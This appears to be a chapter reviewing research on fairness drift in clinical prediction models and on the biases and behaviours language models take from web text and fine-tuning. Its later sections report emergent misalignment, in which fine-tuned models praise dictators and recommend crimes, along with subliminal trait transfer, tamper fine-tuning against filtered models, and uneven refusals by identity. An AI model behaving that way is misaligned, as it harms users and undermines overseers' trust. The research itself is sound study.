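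*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found no decline in performance over six months at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The team trained the new version of Epic's model on about 250,000 local visits from early 2023. They then ran it on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024 without showing staff the scores, so it could not influence care. Its AUROC was 0.89 for the definition of sepsis it had trained on, with no drift in the weekly figures. Against two other definitions in common use, the same scores gave AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.94, so the choice of definition affected AUROC more than six months of use did.

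The two hospital studies conflict less than they seem to. Dutta and colleagues followed the model for less than six months and checked each week how well it ranked patients. Over a similar period, the AUROC of Kopanitsa's system A fell by only 0.01. Its early problem was calibration, which Dutta's weekly checks did not measure. Dutta's stable result is still good evidence that a model trained on recent local records can keep ranking patients well for about a year after the training data ends.

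A hospital can get some idea of how well a model will stay accurate over time before putting it into use. Vela and colleagues recommend running their ageing test on past data and choosing a model partly for its stability. For the Basel weather data, that would have meant choosing the linear model over the neural network, although both were accurate when new.

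## Why a model that passed a fairness test can fail it in use

A hospital's alert can pass a fairness test at launch and fail it a year later, even if it has become no worse at detecting illness.

### When one group's base rate changes

In both groups, the alert from the first fairness example catches 80% of deteriorating patients and wrongly flags 10% of stable ones. If the deterioration rate at launch is 20% in each group, the alert satisfies equalised odds, demographic parity and predictive parity.

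An infection then spreads in group A and doubles the group's base rate of deterioration to 40%. Deteriorating patients in the group look the same as before, and so do stable ones, so the alert's true and false positive rates don't change.

| | Base rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Patients warned about | Warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups at launch | 20% | 80% | 10% | 24% | 67% |
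| Group A after the infection | 40% | 80% | 10% | 38% | 84% |
| Group B after the infection | 20% | 80% | 10% | 24% | 67% |

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, derive the general rule. With *b*, *T* and *F* again standing for a group's base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, it is:

share warned about = *bT* + (1 − *b*)*F* = *F* + *b*(*T* − *F*)

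Equalised odds compares only *T* and *F*. Neither depends on *b*, so it survives any change in base rates. Demographic parity compares the shares warned about, which rise with *b*. Here *T* − *F* is 0.7, so a 20-point rise in the base rate adds 14 points to the share. Parity survives only if the change in *b* multiplied by (*T* − *F*) is the same in both groups. When the error rates are equal, both base rates must move by the same number of points. (A remark in the paper also treats changes in the same proportion as safe, but its own equation does not support that in general.)

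The odds that a warning is correct are *b*/(1 − *b*) × *T*/*F*, so predictive parity would continue to hold only if the odds of deterioration changed by the same factor in both groups. When Asiaee and Aryan varied the base rates in simulated data, the gap in equalised odds stayed at about 0.03, while the gap in demographic parity rose from near zero to more than 0.2.

The alert in this example has not become worse for anyone. Group A gets more warnings because more of its patients are ill. But an organisation that has promised demographic parity, or must demonstrate it to a regulator, would be in breach even though it had not changed the model.

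### When the patients change as well

The rule assumes that each group undergoes only label shift, which Asiaee and Aryan consider most plausible when people's exposure or underlying risk changes. A new treatment, scanner or disease definition can break this assumption, as can a change in which patients arrive.

The heart unit is an example of the last kind. Take the simple alert that goes off for every high pulse, and suppose the new unit admits only patients from group A. Before the unit opened, the alert caught 67% of deteriorating patients and wrongly flagged 14% of stable ones in both groups. In group A it now catches 89% and wrongly flags 39%, so its rates differ between the groups and it fails equalised odds. It passes predictive parity because 40% of its warnings are still correct in both groups. After the infection, equalised odds held but predictive parity failed.

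Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out which measures we should expect to be equal across groups, depending on how the groups differ. If only the base rates differ, any model that ignores group membership has equal error rates. If only the mix of inputs differs, a given score from a well-fitted model corresponds to the same risk in every group, but the model's error rates generally differ. If ill patients look different in each group, a model needs group membership as an input for a given score to correspond to the same risk in every group, and its error rates may still differ.

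They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable test of fairness when the data accurately reflects real disparities between groups. They suggest also comparing performance after reweighting the test patients so that each group has a similar mix. If the performance gap disappears, the difference in mix explains it. This comparison can still mislead if the test data leaves people out in unknown ways.

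Real changes rarely follow the infection example exactly. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used data from 2013 operations at US veterans' hospitals to train models that predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then tracked the models' performance every quarter until 2023. The study covered about 1.7 million operations. In the pneumonia model, the share of patients without pneumonia who were correctly classified fell for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients. A change in base rates alone could not have caused this, because it leaves each group's false positive rate unchanged.

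Whether the gap between women and men grew or shrank also depended on the measure. As the pneumonia model aged, the gap in accuracy widened, while the gap in calibration narrowed. The narrowing was hardly an improvement, because it resulted from worse predictions for men.

### 3,456 chest X-ray models

Moving a model to another hospital can change the base rates, the patients and the equipment at once. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested how such a move affects fairness. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, covering every combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. They then tested the models on five other X-ray collections, from California, Maryland, Spain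 and Vietnam. They measured unfairness as the gap between groups in how often a model classified ill patients as healthy, the more dangerous error.

Yang and colleagues measured how much each model had encoded about patients' demographics by freezing it and training a simple classifier to predict each patient's group from the model's internal representation. Models that encoded more had larger error gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising a normal X-ray, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. Some gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points. These are correlations, and Yang and colleagues note that a model can encode a patient's group without using it to make predictions.

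In Boston the gaps were fairly easy to close. For enlarged hearts, ordinary training left a 20-point gap in the rate of missed cases between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial training closed it with little loss of overall performance. (In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the first network's representation, and the first is trained to make those predictions fail.) But for recognising a normal X-ray, models with smaller error gaps tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

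The improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. For each of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, the researchers checked whether the models that were fairest in Boston were also fairest elsewhere. In five combinations the correlation was negative, meaning that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more it was positive but weak. The correlations ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and age, to −0.50, for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race. Overall performance carried over well in every case, so a hospital that checked only overall performance would have missed the loss of fairness.

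One model trained in California to recognise normal X-rays declared ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, opening a gap of about 3 points.

The models that stayed fairest on outside data were those that encoded the least about patients' demographics. The researchers compared ways of choosing among models whose overall performance was close to that of the best ordinary one, using 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and patient grouping. Choosing the model from which the patient's group was hardest to predict led to smaller fairness gaps on outside data, on average, than choosing the model that was fairest in Boston. Among the training methods, adversarial removal of group information did best. The evidence on race is more limited because only one of the five outside datasets recorded it.

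### Should a model know the patient's group?

*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, a September 2026 paper by Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, argues that developers can create new bias by removing all demographic information. It distinguishes two kinds of removal.

Overall removal makes the model's internal representation look the same, on average, for every group, which leads to demographic parity, where the model flags the same share of each group. Suppose 40% of group A and 20% of group B deteriorate, and the alert must warn about 30% of each. Even if the model ranks patients perfectly, 10 of every 100 patients in group A will miss a warning they needed, and 10 of every 100 in group B will get a false alarm. Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

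The other kind removes group information separately for each outcome, so that ill patients look alike across groups and so do healthy ones. This leads to equalised odds and lets the groups' overall rates differ.

The researchers tried both on seven tasks. They deleted half of the positive examples from one group to widen the differences in base rates. AUROC again measures how well a model ranks people.

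| Task | Equalised-odds gap, ordinary training | Gap, overall removal | Gap, removal within outcomes | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, overall removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US incomes | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Dutch census | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Crime in US communities | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Credit default in Taiwan | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
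| Reoffending | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Overall removal widened the gap in four tasks and narrowed it in three, including both X-ray tasks. Removal within outcomes narrowed it in six. It also held up better when the researchers changed the base rates after training, as Asiaee and Aryan's result predicts. But if ill patients in one group tend to be more severely ill, removal within outcomes hides this real medical difference by making them look like the other group's ill patients. It also generally makes the same score correspond to different risks in different groups.

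These results conflict with Yang's less than they appear to. Yang and colleagues left out models whose performance fell more than 5% below the best ordinary one. That rule would have excluded all five of Parikh's non-medical models, which lost more than that under overall removal. It would have kept both X-ray models, whose gaps shrank. The studies also differ in what they compared: Yang's main comparison was between hospitals, while Parikh's was mostly within one population with artificially altered base rates. They still disagree on one point, because Yang and colleagues also tested an adversarial method that works within outcomes, the kind Parikh and colleagues prefer, and the overall version transferred better.

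Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that removing group information can help when that information helped to predict the label in training but is no longer useful once the model is in use. Suppose a hospital has a cancer unit for men, so its male patients more often have fluid around the lungs. A model trained there may learn to score men higher, and then miss the condition in women at a hospital without such a unit. Removing information about sex would help at the second hospital, but it would do harm where a disease really is more common in men or looks different in them.

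Removing only some of the demographic information may offer part of the benefit with a smaller loss of performance. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) erased the information about age, race and sex that a linear model could read from X-ray representations. Before the erasure, classifiers built on one foundation model missed illness more often in patients under 40 than in the largest age group, by 16.7 percentage points. The erasure reduced this gap to 5.4 points, but with another foundation model the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1. For patients over 80, the first model's gap changed direction, from 2.7 points in their favour to 3.5 against them. AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.02. A more flexible classifier could still identify sex almost perfectly from the second model's representations, so the erasure was far from complete. All the test patients came from the same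 collection as the training patients, so the study doesn't show whether the benefit would transfer to other collections.

Developers can also reduce demographic encoding without knowing which group anyone belongs to. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) randomly rotated, stretched and distorted the training images. Their chest X-ray models became worse at identifying demographics, and differences in error rates shrank by about 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. Most methods for removing demographic information fail to remove it completely, so Parikh and colleagues suspect that many of the reported benefits come from mildly constraining the model in this way.

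A representation that looks fair for one task may not be fair for another. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) reused supposedly fair representations for new predictions. On health data, the gap in demographic parity could be larger than with an ordinary representation when the new task had little to do with the original one. A developer who builds on someone else's "fair" model therefore has to test it again for the new purpose.

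### Correcting a model after release

The usual response to a drifting model is to update it for all patients together. Davis and colleagues did this with each of their models two to six times, recalibrating whenever overall calibration slipped. The updates returned the readmission model's accuracy gap between women and men to about its original size, but only slowed the gap's growth in the death model. In the pneumonia model, they didn't affect the accuracy gap, and they improved calibration more for men, who made up 91% of the patients, than for women. This left a larger calibration gap than if nobody had updated the model.

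Remedies aimed at particular groups need different data:

| Remedy | Data from the new setting | Must the system know each person's group in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Re-estimate each group's base rate | Inputs and group membership, but no outcomes | Yes |
| Reset thresholds to equalise positive decisions | Scores and group membership, but no outcomes | Yes |
| Reset thresholds to equalise error rates | Scores, group membership and outcomes | Yes |
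| Train for stability | None, but the training data must record groups and outcomes | No |

Re-estimating base rates is attractive because a hospital can count warnings long before it knows all the outcomes. Rearranging the equation for the share warned about gives

*b* = (share warned about − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

If the alert starts flagging 38% of group A, the group's estimated base rate is (0.38 − 0.1)/0.7 = 40%. With 500 patients, this estimate is typically off by about 3 percentage points. The hospital can then apply the label-shift correction to that group's scores.

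The estimate is badly wrong when its assumption doesn't hold. After the heart unit opens, the alert goes off for half of group A, and the same calculation gives a base rate of 69%, when the true rate is 22.5%. The number of alerts would look plausible, so the hospital has to check some real outcomes before relying on the estimate.

Asiaee and Aryan combine re-estimated base rates with new thresholds that give every group the same share of positive decisions. In a simulated test, this cut the demographic parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020, but it raised the equalised odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15 and lowered accuracy from 82.7% to about 81%. Resetting the thresholds without estimating base rates cut the parity gap almost as far, to 0.023. The estimates are therefore more useful for correcting risk scores and predicting how many errors a model will make than for restoring parity.

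The hospital would be wrong to restore parity. If it limited warnings to 24% of group A when 40% of the group deteriorates, even the best possible alert would miss 16 of every 40 deteriorating patients. The current alert misses 8.

Thresholds that equalise error rates make more sense on a ward, and good evidence suggests the gaps often arise from thresholds. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. No model ranked patients significantly better for one racial group than for another. But with one threshold for everyone, false positive rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps in those models were 12 and 6 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. The pattern was the same in 299 further models, including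 some built on representations learned from racially balanced data.

Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining each group's thresholds before retraining, though they did not test whether new thresholds would remove the gaps. Finding new thresholds requires outcome data from each group. To estimate a true positive rate of about 80% to within 5 points, a hospital needs roughly 250 deteriorating patients per group, or 1,250 patients per group if a fifth of them deteriorate. New thresholds also mean treating two people with the same score differently because of their group, and they can't help if the model ranks one group's patients badly.

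Training for stability is meant to avoid later corrections. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) combines classifiers trained with different group weights, looking for a combination whose rate of positive decisions changes little when the mix of groups changes. Suppose a model accepts 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group's share of the population rises from 0% to 100%, the overall acceptance rate falls from 80% to 40%. That 40-point fall equals the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates, so making the overall rate more stable also narrows the gap.

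The resulting guarantee holds for any mix of groups, so the developer doesn't need to know the mix in advance. For demographic parity, it assumes that the base rate and the typical inputs within each group stay fixed, so it would not have covered the infection in group A. A second version, for equal true positive rates, allows base rates to change but assumes that the typical inputs for people with a given outcome in each group stay fixed. If they do, true positive rates that were equal before would stay equal after a change in base rates even without the guarantee.

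## What language models take from web text and fine-tuning examples

A hospital that trains its own alert system can at least list the patients in its data. If it buys a chatbot to draft discharge letters, it cannot list the training documents, because the underlying language model learned from billions of them and nobody chose them one by one.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, most of it from the web. In fine-tuning, it trains on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. People or other models then rate its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that were rated highly. Developers call the stages after pretraining "post-training". All the stages adjust the same parameters, the numbers that determine the model's output, so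 a later stage can hide something the model learned earlier without removing it.

### A corpus nobody can read

FineWeb, a public collection of web text for pretraining, holds 48.6 billion documents, according to *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025). Reading one document per second without sleeping would take a person about 1,500 years. Developers therefore know their data only through samples, word counts and automatic classifiers, which make mistakes.

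*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about how they filter text. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 did not mention filtering for harmful content.

C4, an older collection of 365 million documents, is open to inspection. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that 51.3% of a sample of its pages sat on servers in the United States. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Pakistan 0.06%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. (A server's location is only a rough guide to where a page's author lives.)

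### From word counts to associations

In pretraining, the label is simply the next word. If *p*(*wᵢ*) is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, training minimises

average loss = −(1/*n*) × [ log *p*(*w₁*) + … + log *p*(*wₙ*) ]

This average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word comes next in the text. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 descriptions of people from each of two towns, and 30 descriptions from the first town and 10 from the second use the word "lazy" for them. The best predicted probabilities for "lazy" are then 3% for the first town and 1% for the second. A sincere insult, a joke and a quotation in an article about prejudice all count the same in the formula.

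Suppose a user asks which of two people, one from each town, is lazy. The counts imply a 75% chance that "lazy" describes the person from the first town. A chatbot that always gives its most probable answer will name that person every time, which exaggerates the three-to-one pattern in the text.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* looked for a link between the text in C4 and the bias of a model trained on it. The researchers took a model pretrained on C4 and asked it 294,000 questions that each compared two ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The answers favoured Jewish people and disfavoured Arab people. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in the corpus's *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera, so it depends on which websites are included. The link between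 the text and the answers is only a correlation, because the researchers did not retrain the model on different text to see whether its answers changed.

### Prejudice against a dialect

A model can also associate traits with a group that the prompt doesn't mention. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. They paired 2,019 tweets in the dialect with translations into standard American English, such as "I be so happy" with "I am so happy". They then put each version into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of the words that might follow. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the dialect version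 and 0.2% after the standard one, it associates the word with the dialect.

The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports that the words GPT-4 linked most strongly to African Americans included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious" when the prompt named the group, but "suspicious", "aggressive" and "loud" when it only quoted African American English. The models tested also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. In murder cases, they sentenced 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers to death. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not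 explain the results.

Hofmann and colleagues think the difference arises because developers and raters recognise and remove open racism but seldom notice prejudice against a dialect. This is plausible, but the study did not trace the associations to particular training text. Several of the models were commercial products at the time, but the trials were hypothetical, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

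### Did explicit and hidden bias fall together?

Later studies compared models before and after post-training. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used two versions of Llama 3 70B that shared the same pretraining data. In the explicit test, the model said whether it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". In the hidden test, it paired "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver"; random pairing would score 50%. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) followed two much smaller Llama models through post-training.

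| Study | Models | Explicit bias, before and after | Hidden bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Favourability rose from −0.22 to 1.05 | No significant change (−1.15 and −1.03) |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Fell from 49.6% to 8.1% | Rose from 64.1% to 91.4% |
| *Explicit vs. Implicit* | Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | Fell, to near zero in the 3B model | Roughly stable |

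(Favourability runs from −2 to 2, and higher is better.)

Explicit and hidden bias did not fall together in any of the three studies. The rise to 91.4% is hard to interpret, though, because "black" is also a colour. When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the score after post-training was 38.5%, below chance. They found that post-training had made the model more likely to represent the two words as colours, which they think kept its safety training from taking effect. Making a smaller Llama model represent the words as races lowered its hidden bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. The 91.4% score therefore reflects how the model handles an ambiguous word as well as what it associates with Black people.

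Comparing dialects tests for bias more directly, and newer models still show it. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rated the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits. All three rated the dialect versions as less articulate, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, but their ratings for determination hardly differed between versions. The gaps generally grew when a model rated both versions together, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. Recruiters who use a model to rank candidates would also be having it compare them side by side.

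Telling the models which dialect they were reading often made the side-by-side gap larger. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the 2024 study, but both results can be right because that study named African Americans and theirs named the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to give both versions the same score, which reduced the gap for about half of the traits but had inconsistent results in side-by-side ratings. Instructions don't reliably solve the problem either. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) told Claude Haiku to ignore dialect, and Haiku's average bias score was still 3.34 for African American English and 2.67 for standard English.

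A user's stated or implied identity can also change how cautious a model is. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) draws on more than 24,000 responses from Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B on sensitive subjects. The models refused more often when users said they were Black. When the request was in African American English, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers were more negative in tone. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts with a language model's help, so real speakers might get different results.

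In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the AI security company Enkrypt AI tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They conclude that models resist stereotypes on obvious tests and repeat them on subtle ones, but their figures are more mixed. When asked outright to choose between groups for a role, the models refused 16.1% of the time and gave the stereotyped answer in 98% of the remaining cases. That share was 81.5% in sentence completion, a subtler test. Their evidence that safety training is lopsided is clearer. The models refused 13.6% of fill-in-the-blank questions about race when the description was negative and 3.4% when it was flattering.

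A developer therefore can't judge a model's hidden bias from a good score on explicit questions. Most of the recent tests used small or mid-sized models, and none covered the strongest ones on sale in late 2026.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

If a document never enters the corpus, post-training does not have to suppress what the model would have learned from it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology text that could help someone build a weapon. Their full filter works as follows:

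1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology.
2. A program searches every document in the corpus for those terms. About 92% of documents contain too few to matter and stay in.
3. A classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, gives each remaining document a hazard score.
4. The program deletes documents that score above a threshold.

The screening used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every pretraining document the word search caught, or 8.42% of the total.

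When hazardous documents are rare in training data, a filter can delete more harmless documents than hazardous ones. If 5,000 of a million documents are hazardous, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest deletes 4,750 hazardous documents and 19,900 harmless ones.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, and tested them on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They removed questions that models could guess from the options alone, because always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test. On a harder version that hid the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

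The main advantage of filtering was that the models resisted attempts to restore the removed knowledge through fine-tuning. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and existing safeguards often fail within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of hazardous biology text. But that attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a well-funded group could train for much longer. Filtering also gave no protection when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and a chatbot that can search the web could find such passages.

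Two later studies used medical text as a harmless stand-in for harmful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Its largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents were filtered, the fraction was about 1/30. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training the model to do worse on medical text during pretraining. Bringing that model up to an unfiltered model's level then took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone.

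*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the explanation for why filtered models resist tampering. The researchers rescaled some of the parameters in O'Brien's unfiltered model without changing its outputs. The rescaled model then relearned the material more slowly than the filtered one, although no data had been removed. Slow relearning alone therefore doesn't prove that missing knowledge protects a model. The finding that filtered models start with less knowledge of the material still stands.

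A model that has never seen harmful text may not recognise it. Rathi and Radford cite two studies in which removing toxic text made it harder to train models to respond properly to toxic requests. They found the opposite for medicine, where their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones. This may be because a model can identify a medical question without knowing the answer, but may need to have seen many insults to recognise one.

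These are all research models. Rathi and Radford say that most leading developers do some basic filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what the filtering removed or how well it worked.

### Whose writing the filters remove

C4's filter deleted any document containing a word from a list originally compiled to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* found that the filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Only 31% of a sample of deleted documents belonged to mainly sexual topics, while others were about medicine, law or same-sex marriage.

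Newer filters are often classifiers, which can take context into account. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans. The dialect's share of documents in the corpora they examined ranged from 0.0009%, in a collection limited to educational text, to 0.18%. These shares may be overestimates, because human readers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents the software had identified.

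Including more of this text would not necessarily help. Native speakers judged that 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were probably not written by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. The same speakers considered about a quarter of the C4 texts they rated to be stereotyping. Even after filtering, a model may therefore learn the dialect partly from caricatures.

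The effect on other groups depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. But a filter that kept only text resembling a collection of popular web pages removed more mentions of men (44.6%) than of women (33.1%). *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, suggests that quality filters may exclude more of this slang from training data than toxicity filters do.

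*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. One of the filters, a word list, flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two student readers would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged text they checked. That figure probably overstates the filters' usual error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

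These results are consistent with the biology experiments, because technical terms for altering viruses are a fairly good sign of the material O'Brien wanted to remove, while the word "gay" is a poor sign that a page is offensive. A developer can reduce the damage by counting deletions for each dialect and group before training and having people who know the dialect read a sample.

### Insecure code and bad advice

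Filters select text by its content, but training examples can also change a model's behaviour on subjects they don't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

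The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The 6% figure better indicates how far the behaviour spread. In two control experiments, models trained on secure code did not develop the behaviour, and models trained on the same insecure code mostly did not when the request explained that the code was for a security course. This suggests that the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the behaviour and that its apparent purpose also mattered.

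Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Fine-tuning on insecure code tends to produce attempts to gain control and violations of privacy, while fine-tuning on bad advice leads to more bad advice, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

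Researchers disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that the examples are evidence about their author. A model trained to continue text has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, and someone who provides dangerous code without a warning is probably careless or malicious in other ways. The rival explanation is that the change is a by-product of training, because some of the parameters that help the model write bad code also affect unrelated answers. The security-course control fits the first explanation, as does evidence from inside the models. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues that found "misaligned persona" features whose activity predicts and controls the behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traced the behaviour in one Qwen model to a pattern that existed before fine-tuning. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*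 points out that each explanation is based on a different mix of models and data, so no study has yet compared them fairly.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites researchers who call fine-tuning only on bad examples unrealistic and recommend mixing in harmless data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested a related remedy by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the standard test. When the prompt also included instructions for a coding assistant, they returned on two of the eight questions, though with low probability. A company that repairs a model this way should also test it with prompts that resemble the faulty examples.

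In all these experiments, researchers produced the misaligned models on purpose. Some started with commercial models, so the risk is real for businesses that fine-tune on their own records, but researchers did not show the effect in any product as its developer released it.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported another kind of transfer, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards. The effect generally required the teacher and student to start from the same model.

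A toy example shows how this could work. Suppose a model's score for "owl" is 2*w* and its score for writing the digit 7 is 5*w*, where *w* is a single parameter. A teacher model and a student model both start with *w* = 1. Training the teacher to favor owls raises its *w* to 1.5, so its score for 7 rises from 5 to 7.5. Training the student only to match the teacher's digits raises its *w* to 1.5 as well. The student's score for "owl" then rises from 2 to 3, although its training data never mentioned owls. If the student were an unrelated model, different parameters might control the two scores, and it would then learn the digits without the preference.

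If this happened widely, it would be a serious problem for filtering, because no word list or human reader could find anything wrong with the numbers, and developers often train models on text that other models have written. But the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Transfer was strongest with an intermediate number of added parameters and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model. It could also disappear when the instructions at the start of the prompt differed from those used in training.

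*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites two other studies that found the effect brittle, but in its own experiments with 30 traits, related traits tended to transfer together, and similar clusters appeared across models and kinds of data. The transfer therefore seems to occur under some training conditions but not others. The evidence comes from teacher and student models that researchers set up for experiments, and it doesn't show that any released chatbot acquired a trait this way.

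### Text about misbehaving AI

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive or turn on people. A model that learns how AI systems behave from this writing might behave that way too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI.

Adding artificial documents about misbehaving AI to the training data notably increased misaligned behaviour. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not eliminate them. These results are stronger evidence than the C4 word counts because the researchers changed the text and measured the result.

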